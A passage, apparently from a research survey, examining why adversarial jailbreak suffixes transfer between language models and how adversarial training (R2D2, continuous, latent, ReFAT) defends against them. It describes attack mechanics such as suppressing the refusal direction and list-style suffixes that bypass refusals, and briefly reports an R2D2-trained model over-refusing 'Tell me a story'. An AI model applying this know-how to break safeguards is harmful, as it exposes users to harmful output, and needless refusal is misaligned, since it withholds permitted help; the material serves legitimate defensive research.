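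Adversarial images transferred only between models that were nearly identical. In one test, the models began with the same weights and had overlapping training data. An image optimized on one of them raised the others' scores for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the model it was optimized on. An image optimized on a model after one pass through its training data had little effect on the same model after three passes.

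Transfer became strong when the search used eight close relatives of the target, except for one target whose developers had trained the component that connects images to the language model before training the two together. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that how a model passes image information to its language model strongly affects transfer.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image may give the search too much freedom. They estimate that there are at most about 10¹⁰⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, but roughly 10 to the power of two million possible images of the size they used. With so many options, a search could exploit the peculiarities of eight models at once without finding a weakness that other models share. This would explain why eight models were as easy to attack as one, and it is consistent with the overfitting in the 2023 text experiment. They did not test the explanation,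 and they say that a different way of optimizing the images might have produced ones that transfer.

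## Whether transfer comes from features the models share

A suffix that GCG found using two versions of Vicuna worked on about a third of requests to GPT-3.5, whose weights the attackers had never seen. A suffix that exploited only accidents in one model's weights should not work on another model. One explanation is that models trained on similar data learn similar features, and some suffixes exploit the ones they share. Researchers first developed this idea for image classifiers, which most of the controlled experiments still use.

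### Fragile patterns in the training data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposed that many adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the training data that people cannot see. Training rewards accuracy, so a classifier learns to use any pattern that predicts the right label, whether the shape of a dog's ears or a faint texture in the pixels. If an attacker can replace that texture with one typical of cats by changing the image slightly, the classifier can be made to answer "cat" while a person still sees a dog. Two classifiers trained on similar images have probably learned the same textures, so the same change fools both.

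The paper makes this precise with two definitions. Let the label y be +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and let a feature f turn an image x into a number. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst permitted change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose the texture is always +1 or −1 and matches the label on 90% of images. The first average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If a tiny change can always flip the texture, the second average is −1. Ear shape might match the label on only 70% of images, so its first average would be 0.4. Its second average would also be 0.4 if no tiny change affects it. Ordinary training favours the texture because it predicts the label better and the training doesn't penalize fragility.

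To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looked mislabeled to people. For each photograph, they picked a new class, changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier put the photograph in that class, and made the new class its label. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

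The new classifier did well. Almost nothing in the training pictures except the small pixel changes could have taught it what a cat looks like, so those changes must have contained information that also applies to real cats. This is hard to explain if adversarial changes are only noise that happens to cause errors in one network.

Some of the information may have come from ordinary, robust features rather than the kind the hypothesis requires. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, points out that changing a picture towards "cat" can add faint traces of robust cat features. When the new classes were random, Goh attributes at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy to such traces. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a version in which the new class depends on the old one, so that every dog is relabelled as a cat, for example. A classifier that relied on the visible features in that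 version would call real dogs cats.

Other adversarial examples seem to be accidents. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed some that reflect quirks of a classifier rather than any property of the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and note that a new model cannot learn anything general from those examples. They claim only that fragile features are one source of vulnerability, and that the resulting vulnerability will persist unless training discourages models from using them. Schaeffer and colleagues' adversarial images look more like Nakkiran's examples, since they worked on all eight models they were optimized on and on no others.

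The hypothesis would have to be modified to apply to suffixes, because its definition of a fragile feature depends on changes too small for a person to notice, and anyone can see twenty strange tokens at the end of a request. The idea might still hold in the sense that the tokens contain patterns that predict a compliant answer in the data many models learned from.

### Interference between crowded features

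A rival explanation places the weakness in how a network stores features. Networks seem to represent many more features than their activations have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Three directions cannot all be perpendicular on a flat sheet of paper, and thousands of features cannot all be perpendicular in a space of a few hundred dimensions. Features therefore overlap, and activating one slightly changes how strongly the network registers others:

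reading of feature j = activation of j + Σ (activation of i × overlap of i with j)

The sum runs over all the other features. On ordinary inputs few features are active at once, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can choose an input that makes it add up. Suppose an assistant is trained to keep the endings of detective novels secret and has a feature for "this question asks for an ending". A question activates this feature at 1, and a suffix activates twenty unrelated features at 0.4, each with an overlap of −0.1 with the first. The first feature's reading drops to 1 − 20 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.2, and the assistant may no longer treat the question as one about an ending. The suffix would look like nonsense because the twenty features have nothing to do with endings.

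Models would share this weakness if they arranged their features in similar ways. Gorton and Lewis (2025) say in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition can also explain the relabelling experiment. They suggest that an adversarial change activates a combination of useful features that interfere with the target, so a classifier trained on such changes still learns something useful.

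Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition and vulnerability to attack each affect the other, using toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition and made the networks easier to attack. Training the networks to withstand attacks reduced superposition. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of this training, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in a real model. They measured superposition indirectly, by how accurately a second network could break the classifier's activations down into separate features. The breakdown was more accurate for versions trained to resist attacks, which suggests less superposition.

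Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on transfer in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained small networks on synthetic data in which each input number was evidence for one class, and the right answer was the class with the most evidence. By controlling which inputs tended to occur together, they controlled how freely a network could arrange its features. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starting points settled on different arrangements, and attacks transferred between them 5% of the time. When the inputs occurred together in pairs, transfer rose to 33%. When correlations between inputs linked all the classes, the arrangements were nearly identical and transfer reached 98%.

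Attacks on these networks also depended on superposition, in which a network represents more classes than it has dimensions. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Every input was real evidence for its class, so the data contained no fragile shortcuts of the sort that Ilyas and colleagues describe. Superposition was enough to make the networks vulnerable, though Stevinson and colleagues stress that vulnerability may have other causes in other networks.

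They then moved to vision transformers, image classifiers with an architecture like that of language models, and narrowed the layer before the output. As the layer got narrower, the overlap between classes became a better predictor of which classes an attack would disturb. On one set of ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

None of these experiments involved a language model. Crowding does occur in language models. Llama 3 8B, for example, chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using activations with 4,096 dimensions. But that does not show that suffixes exploit crowding. Both explanations also predict that models trained on similar data will share weaknesses, so a suffix transferring between two chatbots is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

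### Suffixes that impose a style

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) provide evidence closer to chatbots in *Unleashing the Unseen*, which applies the features hypothesis to text. They reasoned that if a suffix acts as a feature, it should give the answers to different requests some common characteristic.

They began with 1,000 harmless prompts and used a language model to recast the answers either as poems or as point-by-point lists. For each style they searched for one suffix that made a model answer all the prompts that way. No harmful text was involved in the search. They tried each suffix on 500 other harmless prompts, to see whether the style carried over, and on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench:

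| Suffix learned from | Llama 2: answers in the style | Llama 2: ASR | Mistral: answers in the style | Mistral: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 88% | 0% | 77% | 67% |
| Point-by-point lists | 87% | 68% | 88% | 88% |

A suffix that in effect asks for lists got Llama 2 to answer two thirds of harmful requests. The poem suffix changed the style of harmless answers just as reliably but produced no harmful answers, so a suffix can carry a feature without weakening refusal.

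Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by how strongly each suffix controls the model. They compared the model's final activations for a request plus suffix with those for the request alone and the suffix alone, using versions of the suffixes made of freely chosen numbers, which nobody could type. With the poem suffix on Llama 2, the combined activations correlated more with those for the request (0.95) than with those for the suffix (0.54). With the list suffix, the order reversed (0.47 and 0.78). Suffixes that GCG had found for single requests also outweighed the request, by 0.73 to 0.57, while a row of exclamation marks had almost no influence. The GCG result agrees with Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that GCG suffixes dominate the flow of information to the tokens before the response.

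Lists may work for the simpler reason that they determine how an answer opens. A point-by-point answer usually starts with a number and the first item, which leaves no room for the usual opening of a refusal, whereas a model can write a refusal as a poem. Safety training mostly affects the first few tokens, so a feature that fixes the opening could get past it even if the feature is unrelated to harm. The same would apply when a model learns the style through fine-tuning. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmless lists, it answered 80% of harmful requests, compared with 14% after harmless poems and 20% after an ordinary mixture of harmless examples.

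They also ran the test in reverse. They searched for suffixes using pairs of harmful requests and answers, then added those suffixes to harmless prompts. One suffix made of ordinary tokens worked on 78% of harmful requests to Llama 2 and turned 79% of its answers to harmless prompts into bullet points. Two others, made of freely chosen numbers, led to repetitive answers and answers that resembled BASIC programs. One suffix made the model answer a question about staying healthy with numbered lines of code.

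This reverse test is the weaker half of the evidence. Zhao and colleagues looked for recognizable styles in the answers and acknowledge that not every suffix produced one. The lack of a visible style could mean either that the suffix carried no feature or that they had failed to recognize it, so no result could have counted against the hypothesis. One suffix produced a storytelling style in only 29% of harmless answers but worked on 94% of harmful requests, so its effectiveness came mostly from something other than storytelling.

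The experiments help explain why one suffix works on many requests, since "answer in a list" applies to almost any question. They provide less evidence about transfer between models, because the searches for styles ran separately on each model. People can also see a preference for numbered lists, unlike the hidden textures in the image experiments.

### Which suffixes transfer

Ball and colleagues studied transfer statistically, without deciding in advance what a suffix might mean. For each of four models (Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B), they paired 10,000 GCG suffixes with requests the suffixes were not optimized for, which gave 990,000 pairs per model. They then asked which measurements predicted whether a pair would produce a harmful answer.

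The main measurement uses the refusal direction r, along which a model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests. Let a be the activation for a request alone and a′ the activation for the same request with a suffix. Ball and colleagues define

suffix push = (a · r) − (a′ · r)

A positive value means the suffix moved the model away from refusal. In the earlier example of refusal directions, r was (3, 4), and a question about the ending of novel A had the activation (5, 5). Suppose a suffix moves the activation to (3, 1). Its dot product with r falls from 35 to 13, so the push is 22.

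They also measured how strongly the request points along r before any suffix (a · r) and how far the suffix moves the activation at right angles to r. In the example, this sideways movement is only 0.8. A logistic regression with all three measurements gave these coefficients:

| | Qwen2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 suffixes on Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5 suffixes on Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
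| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 | −0.99* |
| Request's strength along r | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18* | −1.26 | −1.64* |
| Sideways movement | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.59* |

\* Not statistically significant

Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of success when a measurement rises by one standard deviation. A coefficient of 3.05 multiplies the odds by about 21. If a suffix had a 1% chance of working on Qwen, a push one standard deviation larger would raise that to about 18%, other things being equal.

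Suffix push was the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna, where the request's own strength along r mattered more. Sideways movement had a smaller effect. On its own it predicted success on all four models, but for Vicuna and Llama 2 its sign reversed once the regression included push. It may have looked important mainly because suffixes that move activations a long way also tend to move them away from refusal.

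Ball and colleagues also found that a suffix is only slightly more likely to transfer between requests with similar meanings. Similarity of meaning accounted for at most 4.8% of the variation in success, even when they measured it with the model's own activations. A suffix found for a request about fraud is therefore not much more likely to work on another request about fraud than on one about something else. This is what one would expect if suffixes act on a general tendency to refuse, and it fits with SALSA's success in sampling suffixes without reading the request.

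The large coefficients for push don't establish that push itself matters. Push describes the model's state just before it answers, and a model that is about to comply will usually show a weak refusal signal whatever the cause. To test whether push matters, Ball and colleagues changed GCG's loss on Llama 3.2 to reward it. In the best of six settings, the share of combinations that produced a harmful answer rose from 1.4% to 2.1%, but with the strongest reward it fell below its starting level. Rewarding sideways movement raised the share from 1.5% to 2.7%, only 24 more successes in 2,000 attempts.

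In a second intervention, Ball and colleagues had a language model rephrase each request ten times, then checked whether versions that pointed more strongly along r were harder to attack. They were, but the correlations were only −0.18 on Llama 3.2 and −0.08 on Qwen. All these effects go in the predicted direction, but they are much smaller than the regressions might suggest. Choosing the best of six settings after seeing the results also makes the first two effects look larger.

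The comparison of Llama 3.2 and Qwen is the most informative for transfer between models. Llama 3.2's suffixes succeeded on Qwen in much the same pattern as Qwen's own suffixes did. So few of Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama 3.2 that the regression showed no pattern. Ball and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as the more aligned of the two, and a suffix strong enough to break the more resistant model may be more than strong enough to break the other.

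Shared features alone cannot explain this asymmetry. Model A resembles model B exactly as much as B resembles A, so resemblance alone would make attacks transfer equally well in both directions. The target's resistance must also matter. A strong push on the target also doesn't explain why a string found on a different model would produce that push.

### Whether similar models share weaknesses

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) examined whether similarity between models helps explain why jailbreaks transfer. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. These form 380 source-target pairs, counting each direction separately. Every model received the same 10,329 adversarial inputs, made by applying 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, and answered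 each one ten times.

Collecting ten answers to each input let the researchers measure its strength and its success separately. An input's strength on a model is the average score that a judge gives the ten answers for being harmful and useful, and its success is the highest of the ten scores. The researchers then asked whether inputs that were strong on the source model tended to succeed on the target model.

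They measured similarity with harmless prompts only, so that the measure would not depend on how the models refuse. For each of 10,000 prompts, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in one model, did the same in the other model, and compared the lists. The score is the number of prompts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For example, if the closest prompts to a question about bread are about cake, yeast and ovens in one model, and about cake, yeast and wheat in the other, the lists share two prompts out of four and the score is 0.5. The method works even when the models' activations have different numbers of dimensions.

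Among the most similar pairs of models, an attack's strength on the source always predicted its success on the target well. Among dissimilar pairs, the prediction was sometimes just as good and sometimes worse. Similarity therefore seems sufficient for good prediction but not necessary. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, though only six of the 20 were that large, and three of those were 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. Angell and colleagues also averaged the two directions of transfer for each pair, which would hide an asymmetry like the one between Llama 3.2 and Qwen.

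This correlation could arise because similar models tend to have similar developers, training data and refusal behavior. So Angell and colleagues changed the similarity directly. In three pairs of models from different families, they fine-tuned one model on the other's answers to harmless instructions and, to preserve its safety training, on examples of its own refusals. Similarity rose most between Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 2 27B, from 0.28 to 0.42, and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs.

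Transfer increased in all three pairs. Inputs from the fixed collection that were strong on the fine-tuned model succeeded more often on the model it had imitated. This is causal evidence that a model's harmless answers carry information about its weaknesses. It also helps explain why suffixes from Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, worked on GPT-3.5.

It is less certain that more similar representations caused the increase in transfer. Training a model to imitate another model's answers also changes its style, its habits of compliance and which inputs count as strong on it. If fine-tuning made the first model harder to break in general, only the most powerful inputs would count as strong, and those would succeed more often on any target. Similarity also rose early in training and then levelled off, while transfer followed a somewhat different course. Angell and colleagues attribute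 this difference to measuring similarity at a single layer. A useful control would train the same model on a third model's answers and check that transfer to the original target does not rise as much.

Most of the evidence also concerns inputs unlike GCG suffixes. The majority of the 33 strategies are templates or rewrites in readable language, such as role-play, persuasion, or instructions about the format of the answer, along with several simple codes. Two sets of ready-made GCG suffixes make up a small part of the collection. A role-play template may transfer because both models understand role-play, which requires neither a fragile feature nor overlap between unrelated features. The fine-tuning experiment includes a more relevant test, in which GCG suffixes optimized on the fine-tuned models transferred better than suffixes optimized on the originals in all three pairs.

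### Natural prompts and strings made for one model

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes adversarial inputs that are expected to transfer between models from those that are not. It starts with the distribution of all natural text, arranged as prompts and responses, and keeps only the part where the response is harmful. The probability of a prompt x in that part is q̃(x), and the corresponding probabilities under two models are p̃₁(x) and p̃₂(x).

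A prompt is data-specific if q̃(x) is high, meaning that harmful text tends to follow prompts like it in natural text. Because models learn from much the same text, p̃₁(x) and p̃₂(x) should be high too, and the prompt should work on both models. A prompt is model-specific if q̃(x) is low but p̃₁(x) is high. The first model has learned to follow it with harmful text even though natural text rarely does, and other models generally won't share this error.

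For the assistant that keeps endings secret, a data-specific prompt might be the opening of an encyclopedia plot summary, since such summaries usually give the ending. Any model trained on many encyclopedia articles will tend to continue it the same way. A model-specific prompt might be a string of unrelated tokens that makes one assistant reveal the murderer but has no such effect on another.

Hu and colleagues built attacks with Llama 3 8B and tried them on five other models. They sampled natural prompts from a diffusion language model, which fills in missing parts of a text in any order and can therefore generate a prompt that fits a given response. These prompts transferred much better than GCG's inputs, and better than prompts with random changes to their wording.

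The choice of targets probably exaggerated the gap. Two of the five were versions of Llama 3 8B itself whose developers had trained them to withstand attacks. In the paper's separate tests of direct attacks, GCG succeeded on only 9% and 3% of requests to those two models, while the sampled prompts succeeded on 94% and 92%. An attack that seldom works even when aimed straight at a model has little chance of transferring to it. (Hu and colleagues go on to use the sampled prompts for training.)

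Even so, the result agrees with the low average transfer rates that Meade and colleagues found for GCG. It fits less well with the rare suffixes that work on several models. The two categories do not cover these suffixes, which transfer even though they almost never occur in natural text and so have a tiny q̃(x).

Shared features could still explain transfer, because a very improbable string can contain predictive pieces. The altered photographs in the relabelling experiment were also unlike anything in nature, yet a new classifier learned to recognize real cats from them. Similarly, a nonsensical suffix might contain fragments that often come before lists, code or other compliant text. Interference is another possible explanation. The fragments might mean nothing in particular but disturb the refusal signal in any model that packs its features similarly.

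### Faulty representations or incomplete safety training

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks succeed because of a flaw in the representations that models compute, and "not merely" because safety training fails to generalize. On this view, developers cannot solve the problem by training models to refuse more strongly, and should focus instead on separate classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs.

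The fine-tuning experiment is their best evidence that transfer comes from shared features. The first model trained on none of the other model's responses to harmful requests, and the only refusals it trained on were its own. If jailbreaks exploited only gaps in each model's safety training, imitating harmless answers should not have made the two models' weaknesses more similar.

However, making one model's representations more like another's would increase transfer even if the representations were perfectly good and the only fault was that the refusal examples covered too little. Safety training has to work through the representations a model already has. Developers train a model to refuse some harmful requests, and it extends refusal to other inputs according to how it represents them. Two models that group prompts in the same way will therefore extend refusal to the same inputs and miss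 the same ones.

Other findings support the reply. A jailbreak can stop a model from refusing a request that it still represents as harmful, so the information needed for refusal is sometimes present but unused. Changing only the safety training can also have a large effect. Qi and colleagues' deeper training made Llama 2 harder to attack, while Meade and colleagues' imitation of the chat model was easier to break. These models started from the same pretrained weights, so pretraining alone did not determine how vulnerable they were. But fine-tuning also changes representations, and neither group measured by how much.

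To decide between the two views, researchers would need to vary pretraining and safety training separately. They could give two copies of one pretrained model different safety training. One copy would see only plainly worded harmful requests, and the other would also see them in unusual forms, such as codes, rare languages and requests with random strings attached. The copies would have to refuse ordinary harmful requests equally often and score high on the neighbour-based measure of similarity. Researchers would then give a different pretrained model the same safety training as the first copy, search for suffixes on the first copy, and try them on the other two models:

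| Target | Transfer if representations are at fault | Transfer if safety training covers too little |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining, broader safety training | High | Low |
| Different pretraining, same safety training | Low | Low to moderate |

The first row matters most. A low rate there would not by itself show that broader training made the model more robust, because suffixes found on one model often fail on another that is equally vulnerable. Researchers would also have to run new searches directly against the copy with broader training. If those searches took far more computation than those on the first copy, better coverage would have fixed much of the problem without replacing the representations.

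If the new searches succeeded just as easily, a further test could show why. Researchers could train a simple classifier on the model's activations just before it responds, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones when some suffixes are present, and then test it on suffixes from new searches. If the classifier still worked, the activations would still carry the distinction even though the response did not reflect it, and safety training could still improve. If the classifier failed even with varied training data, and the searches had not targeted it, the suffixes would have erased the distinction from those activations, which is the kind of flaw Angell and colleagues have in mind.

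## How adversarial training works on language models

If attacks succeed because safety training covers too few kinds of input, developers can add attacks to the training. In adversarial training, they search for inputs or internal states that make the current model fail, then adjust its weights to make it behave well on them. The search takes most of the computation, so newer methods replace adversarial suffixes with changes to the model's internal states, which take less computation to find. This assumes that a model that resists those changes will also resist adversarial text.

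### The min-max objective

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form while working on image classifiers:

min over θ of E[max over δ in T(x) of L(f(x + δ; θ), y)]

- θ is the model's weights.
- x is an input from the training data, and y is the response the model should give, such as a refusal.
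- δ is a change to the input, and T(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make.
- f(x + δ; θ) is the model's output on the changed input.
- L is the loss, which is high when the model gives the desired response a low probability.
- E is the average over the training data.

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the developer solves the outer minimization. For a suffix attack, T(x) is the set of all strings of a given length, and x + δ is the request x followed by the string δ. The average covers only requests that developers have collected, so a low average does not guarantee good behaviour on other requests.

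Suppose the assistant that keeps the endings of detective novels secret uses two numbers to decide whether to refuse. The first, a, is 1 for any question about an ending. The second, b, measures how closely the wording resembles the examples used to train refusals. It is 1 for a plain question, 0 when suffix A follows the question and −2 when suffix B does. The probability of refusal is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = 0.5a + 1b, and the loss is the negative log of that probability.

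A training step adds 0.5 × (1 − probability of refusal) × a to the first weight and 0.5 × (1 − probability of refusal) × b to the second. Ordinary training takes this step on the plain question, changing the weights from 0.5 and 1 to 0.59 and 1.09. Adversarial training first finds the worst input, suffix B, and takes the step on that input instead, changing the weights from 0.5 and 1 to 0.91 and 0.18.

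| Input | Loss before | After an ordinary step | After an adversarial step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Question with suffix A | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Question with suffix B | 1.70 | 1.78 | 0.46 |

The ordinary step makes the assistant more likely to refuse the plain question but makes the worst case slightly worse, because the assistant now relies more on wording. The adversarial step makes it rely on what the question asks. With suffix B, the probability of refusal rises from 18% to 63%. Suffix A also becomes less effective, although the step did not use it. The tradeoff is that the probability of refusing the plain question falls from 82% to 75%. The developer must then search again, since a different input may now be the worst.

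### Searching for suffixes during training

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, judged that searching for new attacks during training would take too much computation for language models. Adversarial training for images needs fewer than ten gradient steps per attack, while GCG needs thousands of model evaluations and can take hours to find one string. They instead added human-written attacks to the fine-tuning data, but GCG suffixes still worked at least 95% of the time. When they also trained the model away from harmful answers, it began repeating the same token in response to almost every prompt.

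Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, made the search affordable by reusing its results. Their method, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts, each with a target opening that GCG tries to make the model produce. Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw eight prompts from the pool.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each, against the model as it currently is, and return the improved prompts to the pool.
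3. Adjust the model's weights to resist the eight prompts.

Every 50 training steps, R2D2 resets a fifth of the prompts in its pool to keep the attacks varied. Without resets, a run of 500 training steps would draw each prompt about 22 times and give it about 110 search steps in total. Each round of search starts from a prompt that worked on a slightly earlier version of the model, so it needs fewer steps.

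A full GCG search took Mazeika and colleagues 20 minutes on one GPU. Running a new search for each of the eight prompts at every training step would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours, while the whole R2D2 run took 128.

For an attack prompt x′, the loss is

L = −log(1 − p(target | x′)) − log p(refusal | x′) + ordinary fine-tuning loss

The first term in the training loss lowers the probability of the target opening, and the second raises the probability of a fixed refusal. The third trains the model on normal conversations so that it stays useful.

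R2D2 trains a model to resist particular strings and relies on that resistance carrying over to others. It carried over well to new GCG suffixes, which succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Mazeika and colleagues saw smaller gains against attacks unlike GCG.

Training on text found by search has since become more practical. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) used it to defend against prompt injection. A language model rewrote the attacks, and the searches for different training examples ran in parallel. They trained on the strongest of 240 attempts per example and released the attacks, so other developers can reuse them without a new search.

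Chen and colleagues also changed the penalty that preference training usually applies when a model drifts from the original. On an attacked input, the original model tends to obey the attacker, so their loss compares the new model's response to that input with the original model's response to the same input without the attack.

### Continuous adversarial training

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) kept the words of a harmful request and shifted the embedding of each token, instead of searching for new tokens. Embeddings can change by any amount, so the attack can follow the gradient as it would with an image.

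Let E(x) be the embeddings of a harmful request. The search looks for the shift δ* that makes a particular harmful answer most probable, while moving no token's embedding by more than a distance ε. The training loss is then

L = −log p(refusal | E(x) + δ*) + log p(harmful answer | E(x) + δ*) − log p(good answer | ordinary prompt)

Minimizing the first two terms makes a refusal more probable and the harmful answer less probable, even when the shift is applied. The third term preserves the model's behaviour on ordinary data. For this term, Hu and colleagues instead use the KL divergence between the new model's predictions and the original model's on ordinary prompts.

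This differs slightly from the standard min-max objective, in which the attacker maximizes the same loss that the developer minimizes. Here the attacker tries to produce one specific harmful answer, while the developer also wants the model to refuse, so a shift that produces a different harmful answer could go unnoticed.

The second term has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of a harmful answer from 1% to 0.01% reduces the term by 4.6, although the model's behaviour barely changes. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore greatly reduced the reward for lowering either of the first two terms beyond a set point. R2D2's equivalent term would fall by only 0.01 in this case, but they found that using it gave a considerably worse balance between safety and usefulness.

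Training on ordinary data does not always prevent over-refusal. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story", apparently because most harmful requests in its training were also phrased as commands. Their own models refused far fewer harmless commands.

Finding one shift took a total of 20 forward and backward passes through the model, compared with about 2,570 for one update of an R2D2 attack. Gemma gained no robustness from the same kind of fine-tuning without the shifts. Across versions of Gemma trained with different settings, the loss under embedding attacks correlated almost perfectly with the loss under GCG (r = 0.99), but the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that this correlation comes from only four models.

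### Embeddings that match no text

A shifted embedding almost never matches a real token's embedding, so no text would produce it. Rounding it to the nearest token usually doesn't preserve its effect. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that rounding moves an adversarial embedding so far that it loses its effect.

Training a model against embedding attacks can have advantages over training it against text attacks. Gradient-based search reliably finds strong embedding attacks, whereas a weak text search may leave the model with little to learn from. A model that withstands embedding changes no user could make may also withstand the more limited changes possible through text.

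But the training objective does not guarantee that resistance to shifted embeddings will extend to attacks made of real text. Xhonneux and colleagues limited each shift to between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding, and a region that small usually contains no other token's embedding. A suffix also adds new tokens, while the training only shifts existing ones. The method therefore assumes that resistance within these small regions will extend to text outside them. This could happen if both kinds of attack disturb later layers in similar ways. Training against points that no text can reach may also make the model less useful without stopping any real attack. In Xhonneux and colleagues' tests, allowing larger shifts made models more robust but less useful.

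Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give a mathematical reason to expect some protection. They prove that, for a simplified transformer that learns regression tasks, an upper limit on error under a suffix attack falls as training allows larger embedding shifts. But their model's inputs are continuous numbers rather than tokens, so the proof doesn't address the gap between embeddings and text. The upper limit can also fall without any change in the actual error.

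PAIR still often succeeded against Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B, two of the models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained with embedding shifts. In *MixAT*, Dékány and colleagues (2025) found that training on either embedding shifts or searched text alone generalized less well, so they combined the two.

### Latent adversarial training

The shifts can also go deeper into the model. In latent adversarial training, developers perturb the activations in the hidden layers. If f is the part of the model before the perturbation and g is the part after it, the loss on a request x with desired response y is

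L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) choose the perturbation δ to make a particular harmful answer more probable. Earlier versions of latent adversarial training chose δ only to make the desired response less probable. In the 2024 tests, this untargeted method did about as well as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others.

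They perturb four layers spread through the network and set a separate size limit for each. They apply the perturbation only to the prompt tokens, because the attacker and the developer use different responses.

Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesize that perturbing hidden activations generalizes better because hidden layers represent more abstract features than embeddings do. A librarian's catalogue request and a string of nonsense share little text, but both might weaken an assistant's internal signal that a question asks for an ending. A single perturbation that weakens this signal directly could represent both. The method still relies on an assumption about a neighbourhood, now around the model's hidden activations, where it is harder to tell whether any prompt could produce a given point.

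On Llama 3 8B, ordinary refusal training reduced the GCG attack's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9%. Training that perturbed both embeddings and hidden layers reduced it to 0.9%, but this result doesn't show how much of the reduction came from perturbing the hidden layers. This training took about nine times as much computation as refusal training alone, while R2D2 took more than 6,000 times as much.

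*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that training against attacks aimed at particular harmful answers exposes the model to too narrow a range of failures, and proposes a way to search for attacks without a target answer.

### Refusing without the refusal direction

If every successful attack weakens the refusal direction, developers can remove that direction themselves during adversarial training instead of searching for attacks. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) do this with a method called ReFAT, described in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*.

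In the earlier two-number example, a question about the ending of novel A had the activation (5, 5), and removing the refusal direction changed it to (0.8, −0.6). ReFAT would train the assistant to refuse from that second state. A real model has thousands of other numbers in each activation, so it can learn to recognize harmful requests from what remains. The loss has two parts:

L = −log p(refusal | harmful request, direction removed) − log p(good answer | ordinary request)

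During training, ReFAT leaves the direction in place for some harmful requests. The direction changes as the weights change, so ReFAT recalculates it every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Recalculating it adds only half a forward pass per training example on average, and no backward pass.

The method depends on different attacks needing the same internal change to succeed. Yu and colleagues examined GCG, PAIR, a genetic search and handwritten prompts on three models, and found that all four tended to shift activations away from the direction associated with refusal. When they restored that direction to the strength it usually has on harmful requests, leaving the adversarial text in the input, nearly all the attacks stopped working.

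That is much stronger evidence than the single suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied, but it does not show that the attacks worked only by weakening the refusal direction. Adding this direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so restoring it might block an attack that worked in some other way.

Yu and colleagues also say that removing the direction approximates the worst possible change to the activations. They compared it with 99 random directions, and in the last few layers it ranked close to the most damaging. This is a weak test, because in a space of thousands of dimensions almost any random direction will have little effect on refusal. It would have been better to compare it with the most damaging change found by a gradient-based search.

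ReFAT gave the most protection against the change it trains on. With the direction removed, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers 53.3% of the time before the training and 10.4% after it. Against GCG, ReFAT did slightly worse than continuous or latent adversarial training on that model. Some of the suffixes that still worked made the model answer in Italian or in slang, unlike the plain English requests used to define the direction.

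### Circuit breakers

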